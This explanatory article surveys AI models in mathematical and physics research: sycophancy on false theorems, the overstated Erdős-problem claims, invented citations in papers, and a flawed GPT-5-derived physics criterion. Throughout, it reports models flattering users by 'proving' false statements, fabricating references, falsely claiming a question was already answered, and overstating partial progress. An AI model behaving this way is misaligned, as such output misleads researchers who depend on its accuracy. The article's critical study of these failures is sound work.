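Models usually did worse on problems that were too hard for them. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false statements when it could prove the original theorem and 47.7% when it could not. People are therefore most likely to get a false proof when the question is difficult, which is also when they are least able to check it. The errors on theorems GPT-5 could prove show that a model can be capable of rejecting a false statement and still "prove" it.

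In another experiment, Petrov and colleagues edited the conversation to make the false theorem look like the model's own suggestion, which raised the rate by up to 15.6 percentage points. Brooks's requests for a reality check had a similar weakness.

### Which remedies helped

The simplest remedy was to tell the model to check that the problem was correct before solving it. This lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.1 points, to about 36%, and helped other models less. But the gains came mainly from replies that proved the correct theorem without openly saying that the user's version was false. Someone who skimmed such a reply could still believe the model had proved the original claim.

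Asking for a confidence level helped very little. The researchers collected 16 answers to each problem from each of two of Alibaba's Qwen models, then picked the answer with the highest or lowest stated confidence. The best result, a reduction of 6.4 points for the larger model, came from choosing the *least* confident answer.

Having a model repeatedly check and revise its own work lowered the rate by 12.5 points for the smaller Qwen model and 7.6 for the larger. Having it write four answers and choose the best lowered the rate by 5.4 points for the smaller model and 8.6 for the larger. The four answers often included one that didn't accept the false statement as true, but the model often chose one that did, so better choices could have lowered the rate much more. Further training on about 13,000 examples, mostly of good responses to false statements, lowered the smaller model's rate only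 from 55.6% to 51.0%.

### Newer models

The May 2026 test in *Beyond Benchmarks* is a harder successor to BrokenMath that uses false research results. GPT-5.5 passed it 72% of the time, while DeepSeek-v4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese models that anyone can download, each passed only about 14%. The models could not search the web, so a chatbot with search might do better by finding the paper with the true result.

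Ability alone doesn't explain the differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 scored 66% and 67% on research questions with a final answer, but GPT-5.4 scored more than twice as high as Gemini on the false statements.

In October, Yang and Wang (2026) published a related test in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with one valid version and one made physically impossible by a changed value or assumption. The models had to mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies, or about 13%. This is encouraging, though 30 pairs is a small set and Yang and Wang did not insist to the models that a solution existed.

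Yang and Wang then retested four models, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking them to explain any defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. That drop is relevant to Karagila's experience. BrokenMath measures how often models accept something false, so a model could do well on it even if it also rejected true statements. None of these tests measures how often a model invents a mistake in a correct proof because the user has said there is one.

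Some of the models people use are also much weaker than the ones in these tests. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's own device, with general questions rather than mathematics. The model made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist, and refused only 0.7% of questions that did have an answer.

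A user can at least avoid supplying the false premise. In April 2026 an amateur used ChatGPT to solve a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A commenter copied the prompt into *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a discussion started by pr337h4m. The prompt asked for a "proof or disproof", an instruction ChatGPT could have followed whether the statement was true or false. One success doesn't show that the wording made the difference.

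### Karagila's remark about proofs from scratch

Karagila ended the January post by saying that nobody had yet obtained serious results by asking ChatGPT to prove something from scratch, and that models had only helped with specific, well-posed questions, such as getting past a technical obstacle or finding a reference. Later results in 2026 made this out of date. In May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics" (quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*).

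In October OpenAI released a proof in Karagila's speciality. It shows that the axiom of choice does not follow from the Partition Principle, which states that dividing a set into parts never produces more parts than the set has elements. The question was over a century old, and Karagila had promised a bottle of whisky for an answer. In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, Karagila (2026) declined to send the whisky. He had looked at the paper briefly and found it too muddled to follow the strategy, and he objected to a company releasing hundreds of such papers and leaving mathematicians to decipher them. He did not report an error in the proof.

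## The ten Erdős problems GPT-5 was said to have solved

ChatGPT got the mathematics wrong for both Brooks and Karagila. In October 2025, GPT-5 gave correct answers about ten Erdős problems, but an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that it had solved them.

The problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands in papers and letters before he died in 1996. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them in 2023, after finding it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved. Bloom's website gives each problem its own page and marks it as open or solved.

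### Four posts

On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". Bubeck wrote that it had just "solved" problem 339 (the quotation marks are Bubeck's) by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) reports the posts that followed. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made "significant partial progress" on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all had been open for decades.

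Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers Bloom didn't know about that solved the problems. Demis Hassabis, who runs OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil's post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised. Bloom added that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough" without the exaggeration.

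### What "open" meant and what GPT-5 had found

An open label on the site "only means I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", Bloom explained. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies from OpenAI, Sellke and a colleague, Mehtaab Sawhney, take the label to mean slightly more, that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. The labels were often out of date. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, some of them because a user had found a proof that was already years old. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 before finding that a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős" had already solved it.

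Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to each problem, or a screenshot of its page, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress even though the problem was listed as open. The site's problem numbers didn't help, because they date from 2024 and older papers don't use them. Problem 339 appears in a 100-page paper that about 700 works cite, and GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt.

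Two other cases show why people had missed these solutions. Problem 1043 concerns the region of the complex plane where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. Erdős and two co-authors asked whether this region always has a shadow of length at most 2 in some direction. Christian Pommerenke answered no in 1961, with a region whose shadow is longer than 2.386 in every direction. But his answer is a brief remark between two theorems and relies on an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated for Sawhney and Sellke. The solution to problem 515 is a special case of a theorem in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem and uses different vocabulary.

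The OpenAI paper lists ten solutions, one of which covers only the second part of a problem, and ten cases of partial progress, where the posts had eleven. It also describes a new idea from GPT-5 that, along with suggestions from people on Bloom's site, helped to settle problem 848. That was a real contribution to an unsolved problem, but 848 was not one of the ten.

### From "listed as open" to "previously unsolved"

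The mathematics in the ten papers was sound, and GPT-5 had matched each paper to the right problem. The error was about the problems' status. Sellke had said they were "listed as open" on a website, but Weil called them "previously unsolved", which implies that mathematicians knew of no solutions. The change was easy to miss because "found solutions" can mean either working out solutions or coming across them in existing work. The Decoder notes that Bubeck, who knew what GPT-5 had done, used the same ambiguous phrase.

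People added the false claim to the model's output. GPT-5 was told to look for existing solutions, and a reference to a 1961 paper shows that the problem had already been solved before 2025. Anyone who had seen one of the ten answers could have caught the mistake without understanding the mathematics. Readers of Weil's post had to rely on an executive's summary of the answers.

Later accounts introduced new errors. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own, although it had supplied references to other people's papers. The Decoder misquoted Bloom's correction as "a dramatic misinterpretation", a milder charge than the one he made.

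### How people checked later claims to be first

The publicity drew many more people to the site. Two of them, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it the problem was unsolved, so they wrote prompts that made the problem seem easier than it was. Such a prompt gives a model no cue to mention whether its solution is new. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second such mistake, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

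Barreto and Price were more successful in January 2026 with problem 728, which concerns factorials (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). The problem asks how large a + b − n can be if a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how the claimed solution was tested in three stages.

1. **The statement.** Barreto's first proof, on 4 January, answered one reading of a vaguely worded problem. Users of the site agreed on what Erdős had probably meant and called the proof a partial result. GPT-5.2 Pro then extended the argument to the agreed version, which says that the gap can be as large as any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n.
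2. **The proof.** Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned the argument into a formal proof, written in a language called Lean in which a computer checks every step.
3. **The literature.** A user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that people credited to AI, searched for one and found nothing. The site's users then asked Carl Pomerance, whose earlier work was closest to the proof. Pomerance replied that a similar result should follow from a modification of that work, and soon wrote one up.

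The result therefore seems to be new, though only a short step from what Pomerance had already proved. Sothanaphan accepts that an earlier solution could still turn up. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) classifies the problem as open but minor.

Google DeepMind found the same difficulty on a larger scale. In December 2025 Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an agent on the 700 problems then marked open. Another part of the system picked out the answers that might be correct, and mathematicians were able to give a definite mark to 200 of them:

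| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct and already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four by the time of Quanta's article in August, as the team and outside experts searched more of the literature. Feng and colleagues found that this search, together with working out what each problem meant, took longer than checking the proofs. A formal proof can't show that a solution is new, because the computer checks only whether the argument is valid.

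Some of the earlier solutions were in places few people would look. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have realised this. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had also found the remaining solutions years ago but had not thought them worth publishing.

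A wiki that Terence Tao set up records AI results on Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallied its entries up to 30 June. AI had produced results without significant human help on 57 problems for which nobody has found comparable earlier work, and on another 24 for which such work was found afterwards. So about three in ten of the results that first looked new were not, and further searches can only raise that share. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI results across mathematics, presents its list as a set of claims, not a definitive count of solved problems.

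### The unit distance conjecture

Novelty was much easier to judge when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs. In 1946 Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives at least n^(1 + c/log log n), for some positive constant c. The exponent is above 1, but the excess shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no other arrangement could avoid this. The model proved that, for arbitrarily large n, some arrangements have at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. In one explicit version ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed value above zero refutes the conjecture.

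Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter proof, which they checked themselves, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Erdős's grid consists of the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers, and it yields more unit distances as the construction uses more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and used number systems of increasing degree, which roughly means that each element takes more whole numbers to describe. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains that this was hard to think of because the natural first step is to try one other number system. That gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so there is no sign that trying a sequence of them would help.

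Sellke and Sawhney, who had run the October searches, asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used. No one needed a long search for an earlier solution. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems a month before. Most experts also expected the opposite answer, so a published counterexample would have attracted attention. The ingredients of the proof were less new than the result, and Melanie Matchett Wood complained that the model's paper failed to cite closely related work.

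The nine disagree about how much the disproof shows about AI. Tim Gowers misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture, spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished, and was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, whereas a computer might conceivably find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Wood thinks that a group of experts like the nine would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's solution. But knowing that there was a counterexample to find would have been a large part of the work. Gowers had thought about the problem a little without considering that the conjecture might be false, and Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample and failed.

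Wood also warns that one success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof that was wrong. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives some idea of the success rate. Bloom chose 68 important problems that were still open in August 2026, and five models each attempted every problem once, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. The test is strict because it accepts only formal proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved three more with bigger budgets and repeated attempts.

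### Invented references

The papers in the October episode were real, but models also invent papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many invented papers are cited in scientific work. The researchers extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives and looked up each title in two large databases, finding matches for 95.1%. They then used GPT-4o-mini to help discard items that were not academic works and repair badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched, which they searched for in Google Scholar.

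A reference that fails all these searches may still be real, since databases have gaps and authors make typos. The share of references that failed was roughly steady until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and then it rose. Zhao and colleagues count only the references in excess of the earlier level as invented.

| Archive | Main subjects | Invented references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computing | 0.39% |
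| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine (journal articles) | 0.27% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% |

The estimated total of invented references for 2025 is 146,932, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. The method cannot show that any particular reference is invented. The evidence that language models caused the rise is indirect but fairly strong, because the rise came after ChatGPT's release and is larger in papers whose wording suggests AI help. The method may be less reliable for heavily mathematical papers.

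The true number could well be higher. The audit accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so an invented reference that other authors copy can pass as real. Peer review removes few invented references. In a sample of biology preprints, 85.3% of them were still there in the journal versions. The low percentages describe what remains after authors have done any checking, so they don't show that a chatbot's references are almost always real. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 that asked models directly for references, between 19.9% and 91.4% were invented, depending on the model and the subject.

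Searching the web should help, but the audit can't measure by how much because it has no record of which tools the authors used. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the arrival of AI search and research assistants may be part of the reason. Sawhney and Sellke, by contrast, saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely reported finding a correct reference, although it sometimes overstated partial progress. Both work at OpenAI, and their report is informal and gives no error rate.

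Other contributors to the OpenAI collection had mixed results when they asked for mathematics instead of a search. Gowers asked GPT-5 Pro to explain a step in a proof and got a reference to a paper that did not exist. When he complained, it cited a real and highly relevant paper but got the authors wrong. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory, and it responded with the false claim that one of them had already posted the question on a forum and received an answer. It later produced a correct proof, which they thought was new until they learned that Alon had published the same one almost three years earlier. When they asked in a new conversation what was known about the question, GPT-5 Pro cited Alon's paper.

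Checking that a paper exists takes a minute, but checking that it supports the claim can take much longer. In Karagila's test, Gemini cited a discussion about a different type of cardinal, a mistake you wouldn't catch by checking titles. Problem 515 also required a closer check. The 1984 theorem is about "subharmonic" functions, and it solves the problem only if that term covers functions that fall to minus infinity at some points. Mathematicians don't all define it that way, so Sawhney and Sellke had to read the paper closely to make sure that it used this definition.

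## A wrong criterion from GPT-5 in a physics journal

Sawhney and Sellke could compare GPT-5's answers with existing papers. A new idea in theoretical physics is harder to check, because there may be no earlier paper to compare it with. Late in 2025 Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, announced what he thought was the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI. The idea, a criterion for ruling out certain theories, came from GPT-5. Other models had checked the work, and it had passed peer review at Physics Letters B. Within days of the announcement, another physicist showed that the criterion tested for the wrong thing.

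### One model proposes and another checks

Hsu writes in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that the project began as a test of whether several models understood a 2014 paper of his on nonlinear quantum mechanics, a subject he knew well enough to judge their answers. He thought GPT-5 summarised the paper perfectly. When he asked it to extend the results to quantum field theory, which combines quantum mechanics with relativity, it suggested an old method called the Tomonaga–Schwinger formulation and wrote down the equations that became the core of the new paper.

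Hsu had one copy of a model generate each step of the research and a separate copy, told to be sceptical, look for mistakes. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-Max for most of the work and added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 4 for the final rounds of checking. He warned that even PhD students who used AI at the frontier of research would probably produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output".

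The procedure has had successes elsewhere. In *How useful is AI for research?* (2026), Hsu points to a system that added repeated checking and revision to existing models and solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models typically solved only one when they answered in a single attempt. But his own project had some false starts. Models proposed sophisticated links to distant fields that led nowhere, and the chapter list for his Manifold podcast episode about the paper, *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, includes a section on "wild goose chases".

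The journal article credits GPT-5 with a much smaller role than the announcement did. In the acknowledgements of *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), Hsu writes that he used AI models "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". A commenter on Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* (2025) noticed the difference. Readers of the journal alone would not have learned that the criterion came from a model, which was almost all that people learned from the OpenAI executives who publicised the paper.

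### What the criterion was for

In quantum mechanics, the state of a system contains everything that can be known about it, and an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how the state changes. Normally the Hamiltonian doesn't depend on the state. This makes the evolution linear, which means that a system starting in a combination of states A and B ends in the same combination of what A and B would each have become.

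In the 1980s the physicist Steven Weinberg proposed a way to make quantum mechanics nonlinear by letting the Hamiltonian depend on the current state, for instance through the average value of some quantity. According to Physics Today's *Does quantum mechanics have nonlinear terms*, Weinberg did not think ordinary quantum mechanics was in immediate danger, but he hoped to learn from questioning it. If no sensible alternative existed, that might help explain why the theory works so well.

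Relativity makes such alternatives difficult. It forbids signals faster than light, and observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so there is no universal "now". A Hamiltonian that depends on the present state of a widely spread system therefore must not rely on any particular observer's present.

The Tomonaga–Schwinger formulation is useful here because it lets physicists choose the present freely. They represent all of space at one moment as a slice through spacetime, which may be bumpy. They then push the slice forward a little at one point at a time. Two points x and y are spacelike separated if not even light could travel from one to the other. Such points have no fixed order in relativity, so pushing the slice forward at x and then at y must give the same final state as doing so at y and then at x.

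In ordinary quantum field theory, the Hamiltonian is a sum of contributions H(x) from every point in space. The order of the two pushes makes no difference if

H(x)H(y) − H(y)H(x) = 0

whenever x and y are spacelike separated. Physicists write the left side as [H(x), H(y)] and say that the two operators commute when it is zero. The requirement that operators at spacelike separation commute is called microcausality, and *Noncommutative Time in Quantum Field Theory* (2011) sets out the same equivalence between it and the condition on slices.

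GPT-5's suggestion was to find out what this condition requires of a nonlinear theory. If N(x) is the extra, state-dependent part of the Hamiltonian at x, the condition becomes

[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(δ_y N(x) − δ_x N(y)) = 0.

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and δ_y N(x) is how much the extra term at x changes when someone pushes the slice forward at y. It appears in the equation because N depends on the state, which a push at y changes. Hsu proposed this equation as a test that any nonlinear theory must pass to be compatible with relativity.

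### Oppenheim's objection

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, first criticised the paper as unnecessary. The original version of Oppenheim's blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) said that physicists had known the answer for 35 years and that there was no reason to believe the paper was wrong. On 7 December Oppenheim added that, on closer inspection, the criterion did not address the question at all, so an expert critic had also missed the mistake on a first reading.

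Oppenheim's *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written two days later, explains the problem by comparing Hsu's three nonlinear examples with linear Hamiltonians of the same form. In the table, O and P are operators at a single point, and ⟨O⟩ is the average value of O in the current state. The nonlinear versions contain an average where the linear ones contain an operator.

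| What the Hamiltonian at x involves | Linear version | Nonlinear version | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the point x | O(x) | ⟨O(x)⟩O(x) | Both pass |
| Other points y in space | O(y)P(x), added up over y | ⟨O(y)⟩P(x), added up over y | Both fail |
| Points y in the past of x | O(y)P(x), added up over past y | ⟨O(y)⟩P(x), added up over past y | Both fail |

This test detects whether the Hamiltonian is local, meaning that its contribution at each point involves only that point. It therefore separates the top row from the other two and gives the same result whether or not the theory is nonlinear. A test for harmful nonlinearity should separate the linear column from the nonlinear one.

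The top row matters most, because ⟨O(x)⟩O(x) is the kind of term Weinberg proposed. Physicists had known since 1990 that it allows faster-than-light signals, so it was an ideal test of a new criterion, but the criterion failed to rule it out.

Hsu had noticed that Weinberg's term met the criterion if microcausality held, but he then argued that microcausality would not last. In a linear theory, a single operator carries every state forward in time and preserves the relations between other operators. In a nonlinear theory, no single operator does this for all states, so Hsu concluded that operators that commute at the start need not commute later.

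In *AI's First Physics Paper*, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri points out that this shows only that microcausality might fail, and suspects that it doesn't. Lajos Diósi, a physicist who has worked on nonlinear quantum mechanics for decades, then proved in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026) that microcausality holds for terms of Weinberg's type. Once the starting state is fixed, the average ⟨O⟩ at each later moment is a number, so the nonlinear term acts like an external field whose strength varies over time. The evolution from that starting state therefore has an operator U of the usual kind. Carrying A and B forward turns them into U†AU and U†BU, where U† undoes U. Their product is U†ABU, because the U and U† in the middle cancel. If AB equals BA at the start, the two products stay equal.

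Diósi's earlier reply to Hsu, *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026), points out another mistake. Hsu's argument lets both the state and the operators change over time, although a calculation should normally assign each part of the change to only one of them. The two changes cancel, so the average ⟨O⟩ stays at its initial value, which removes most of the nonlinearity Hsu meant to study.

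Diósi and Oppenheim agree that the paper fails, but they describe the problem with Weinberg's term differently. Oppenheim says it violates relativity's symmetry between observers, while Diósi says the equation keeps this symmetry and the problem arises only when somebody makes a measurement.

### How a nonlinear term would let Alice signal to Bob

Nicolas Gisin in 1990 and Joseph Polchinski in 1991 argued that Weinberg's theory allows faster-than-light signals. Their argument uses two entangled particles, meaning particles whose joint state can't be described by giving each one its own state.

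Alice and Bob each hold one particle of such a pair, far apart. Each particle has a spin, which gives +1 or −1 when measured along any axis. An arrow of length 1 can represent an isolated spin in a definite state. Its x, y and z components are the average results of measuring the spin along those axes. The pair is in a singlet state, so if Alice and Bob measure along the same axis, they always get opposite results. Before anyone measures, Bob's spin averages zero along every axis.

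When Alice measures her spin, Bob's spin takes on a definite direction, opposite to her result. In ordinary quantum mechanics she can't use this to send a message, because she can't control which result she gets, and Bob's measurements come out the same on average whichever axis she measures along.

We can now add a term λ⟨Z⟩Z to Bob's Hamiltonian, where Z is his spin along z and λ sets the strength. It turns his arrow about the z-axis at a rate proportional to the arrow's z component, clockwise if that component is negative and anticlockwise if it is positive. Before Alice measures, ⟨Z⟩ is zero and the term does nothing. If she measures along z and gets +1, Bob's arrow points along −z and ⟨Z⟩ becomes −1. Oppenheim uses this case to show that Alice's measurement changes Bob's Hamiltonian at once. But Bob can't yet notice any difference, because his arrow lies along the z-axis and turning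 it about that axis doesn't move it.

To send a signal, Alice needs a second choice of axis. Suppose she can also measure along the axis halfway between x and z. Bob's arrow then points in one of the two directions along that axis, with components of about 0.71 (1/√2) along x and z. Bob waits for a time they agreed on beforehand, long enough for such an arrow to make a quarter turn.

| Alice measures along | Bob's arrow (x, y, z) at first | Way it turns | Bob's arrow after the wait |
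|---|---|---|---|
| z | (0, 0, 1) | Anticlockwise | (0, 0, 1) |
| z | (0, 0, −1) | Clockwise | (0, 0, −1) |
| Halfway axis | (0.71, 0, 0.71) | Anticlockwise | (0, 0.71, 0.71) |
| Halfway axis | (−0.71, 0, −0.71) | Clockwise | (0, 0.71, −0.71) |

Bob's average y value is 0 if Alice chose z and about 0.71 if she chose the halfway axis, whichever result she got. An ordinary magnetic field would turn both halfway arrows in the same direction, giving y values of 0.71 and −0.71, which average to zero. The nonlinear term turns them in opposite directions, so their y values have the same sign and don't cancel.

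Bob can't tell the difference from one pair, since each measurement gives only +1 or −1. But they could share 100 pairs and agree that Alice will measure all of them along the same axis. Bob would get +1 about 50 times if she chose z and about 85 times if she chose the halfway axis. She could send him one bit this way, faster than light, over any distance.

The Tomonaga–Schwinger condition can't reveal this effect because it compares only small steps of ordinary evolution at two places. If the Hamiltonian is local, an ordinary step at Alice's end leaves Bob's average ⟨Z⟩ unchanged. A measurement with a definite result can change that average when the particles are entangled, but the criterion includes neither measurement nor entanglement. Hsu cited Gisin and Polchinski, but according to Diósi's comment he misunderstood their argument. Hsu wrote of nonlinear terms that entangle distant systems,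 whereas Gisin started with systems that were already entangled and showed that measuring one would send a signal.

Gisin's result assumes that Bob's nonlinear term responds immediately to Alice's measurement, although *Nonlinear Schrödinger Equation in Foundations* (2016), also by Diósi, describes the result as covering any deterministic nonlinear version of the Schrödinger equation. In *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026), Fedida and Kent develop a nonlinear theory of gravity without that assumption. Bob's term depends only on events in his past light cone, the region from which light could already have reached him, so Alice's choice of axis cannot affect it before a light signal from her could arrive. Gisin's result therefore doesn't rule out all nonlinear theories, and the question GPT-5 set out to answer was reasonable.

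### What Hsu and Kajuri said in the paper's favour

Hsu's main reply concerned the bottom row of Oppenheim's table. Nonlinear terms like the ones in that row come from a theory that David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran proposed in 2021. They designed it so that each point depends only on averages from its past, and they believe it escapes Gisin and Polchinski's argument. According to Hsu's calculation, the theory fails the new condition. In a comment on Oppenheim's post, Hsu suggested that the condition might be "more powerful than you think" and said the subject deserved a closer look because physicists were still proposing nonlinear theories.

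Kajuri thought that this could be the paper's most important result. Weinberg's theory was already discredited, but Kajuri knew of no published demonstration that Kaplan and Rajendran's theory had trouble with causality. A test that catches only some bad theories can still be useful. A referee may deserve some of the credit for applying the test to this theory, since Hsu's podcast lists it as a "referee-driven test case". Oppenheim, however, considered the paper's treatment of the theory perfunctory, and argues in the later manuscript that Gisin and Polchinski's argument applies to it anyway.

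Fedida and Kent's work gives a reason to doubt Hsu's calculation itself. The nonlinear term in their theory also depends on the past, yet they find that it satisfies the Tomonaga–Schwinger condition. Pushing the slice forward at y can't change an average at a point in the past of x, because y lies outside that point's past. In Hsu's calculation the condition fails because the pasts of x and y overlap, but by Fedida and Kent's reasoning the overlap doesn't violate it. Their theory defines the relevant state differently from Kaplan and Rajendran's, so their result doesn't settle whether Hsu's calculation is wrong.

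Kajuri also gave GPT-5 some credit for the approach. Hsu had given it a large hint by directing it to the state of the whole field, for which the Tomonaga–Schwinger method is a natural choice. Still, it seemed to Kajuri a neat idea, and not an obvious copy of earlier work, to start from the freedom to choose slices and work out what it implies for nonlinear theories. Kajuri would have been quite impressed if a graduate student had thought of it.

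Kajuri found that GPT-5 had missed a relevant result by Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan. They showed that, in more than two spacetime dimensions, the usual kind of operator on a single space of states generally can't evolve even the simplest quantum field between arbitrary slices. Kajuri thought this might invalidate the whole paper, but left open the possibility that some version of the condition would survive. Hsu replied that the difficulty arises only when many small changes to the slice add up to a large one, while the new condition compares two tiny changes. That is a reasonable defence against Kajuri's objection, but it doesn't answer Oppenheim's, which applies even if the Tomonaga–Schwinger method works perfectly.

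The journal does not appear to have corrected or retracted the paper. Diósi's September 2026 article cites it without noting a correction, and in November Fedida and Kent described the paper's analysis as "rebutted". Hsu's February 2026 magazine article describes the discovery without mentioning the criticism. The abstract of a later talk, *AI and Frontier Science Research*, still presents the paper as the first in theoretical physics whose main ideas came from an AI model. That may be true, but the abstract does not mention that the paper's central claim is wrong.

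### Why the other models missed it

Oppenheim asked the leading models of December 2025, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to review the paper. Until prompted, all three failed to notice that its criterion tested the wrong property. Gemini called the work a breakthrough, then withdrew that assessment when Oppenheim mentioned the earlier research. GPT-5.1 did better, observing that the paper contributed nothing new. Once Oppenheim had explained the flaw, GPT-5.1 told him that his challenge was "exactly the right one". ChatGPT had praised Karagila's objection in almost the same words while insisting that a correct proof was wrong, so such agreement is weak evidence of who is right.

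Hsu used several models because "different systems fail in different ways". How much this helps depends on how different the failures are. Suppose that two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 20% of 20%, or 4%, of errors will get past both.

Now suppose that 15 of those 20 percentage points come from a blind spot the checkers share, so both always miss those errors. Each also misses 5 of the remaining 85 points, or about 6%. If these misses are independent, they overlap on only about 0.3 points, so together the checkers miss about 15.3% of all errors.

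| Number of checkers | Errors that all of them miss, if independent | Errors that all of them miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.0% |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the blind spot for research physics. They suggest why an error could survive Hsu's five models and then three newer ones. In the example, about 98% of the errors that get past two checkers fall in the shared blind spot, so a third checker of the same kind would catch almost none of them. Agreement between models is most convincing in the first few rounds of checking, when the models are catching independent slips, and adds little after that.

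Models share many errors on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers that pairs of models gave when both were wrong. In those cases, one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, which is a problem for anyone who picks the two best models and has one check the other.

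*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the practical effect in a test of 15 models. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

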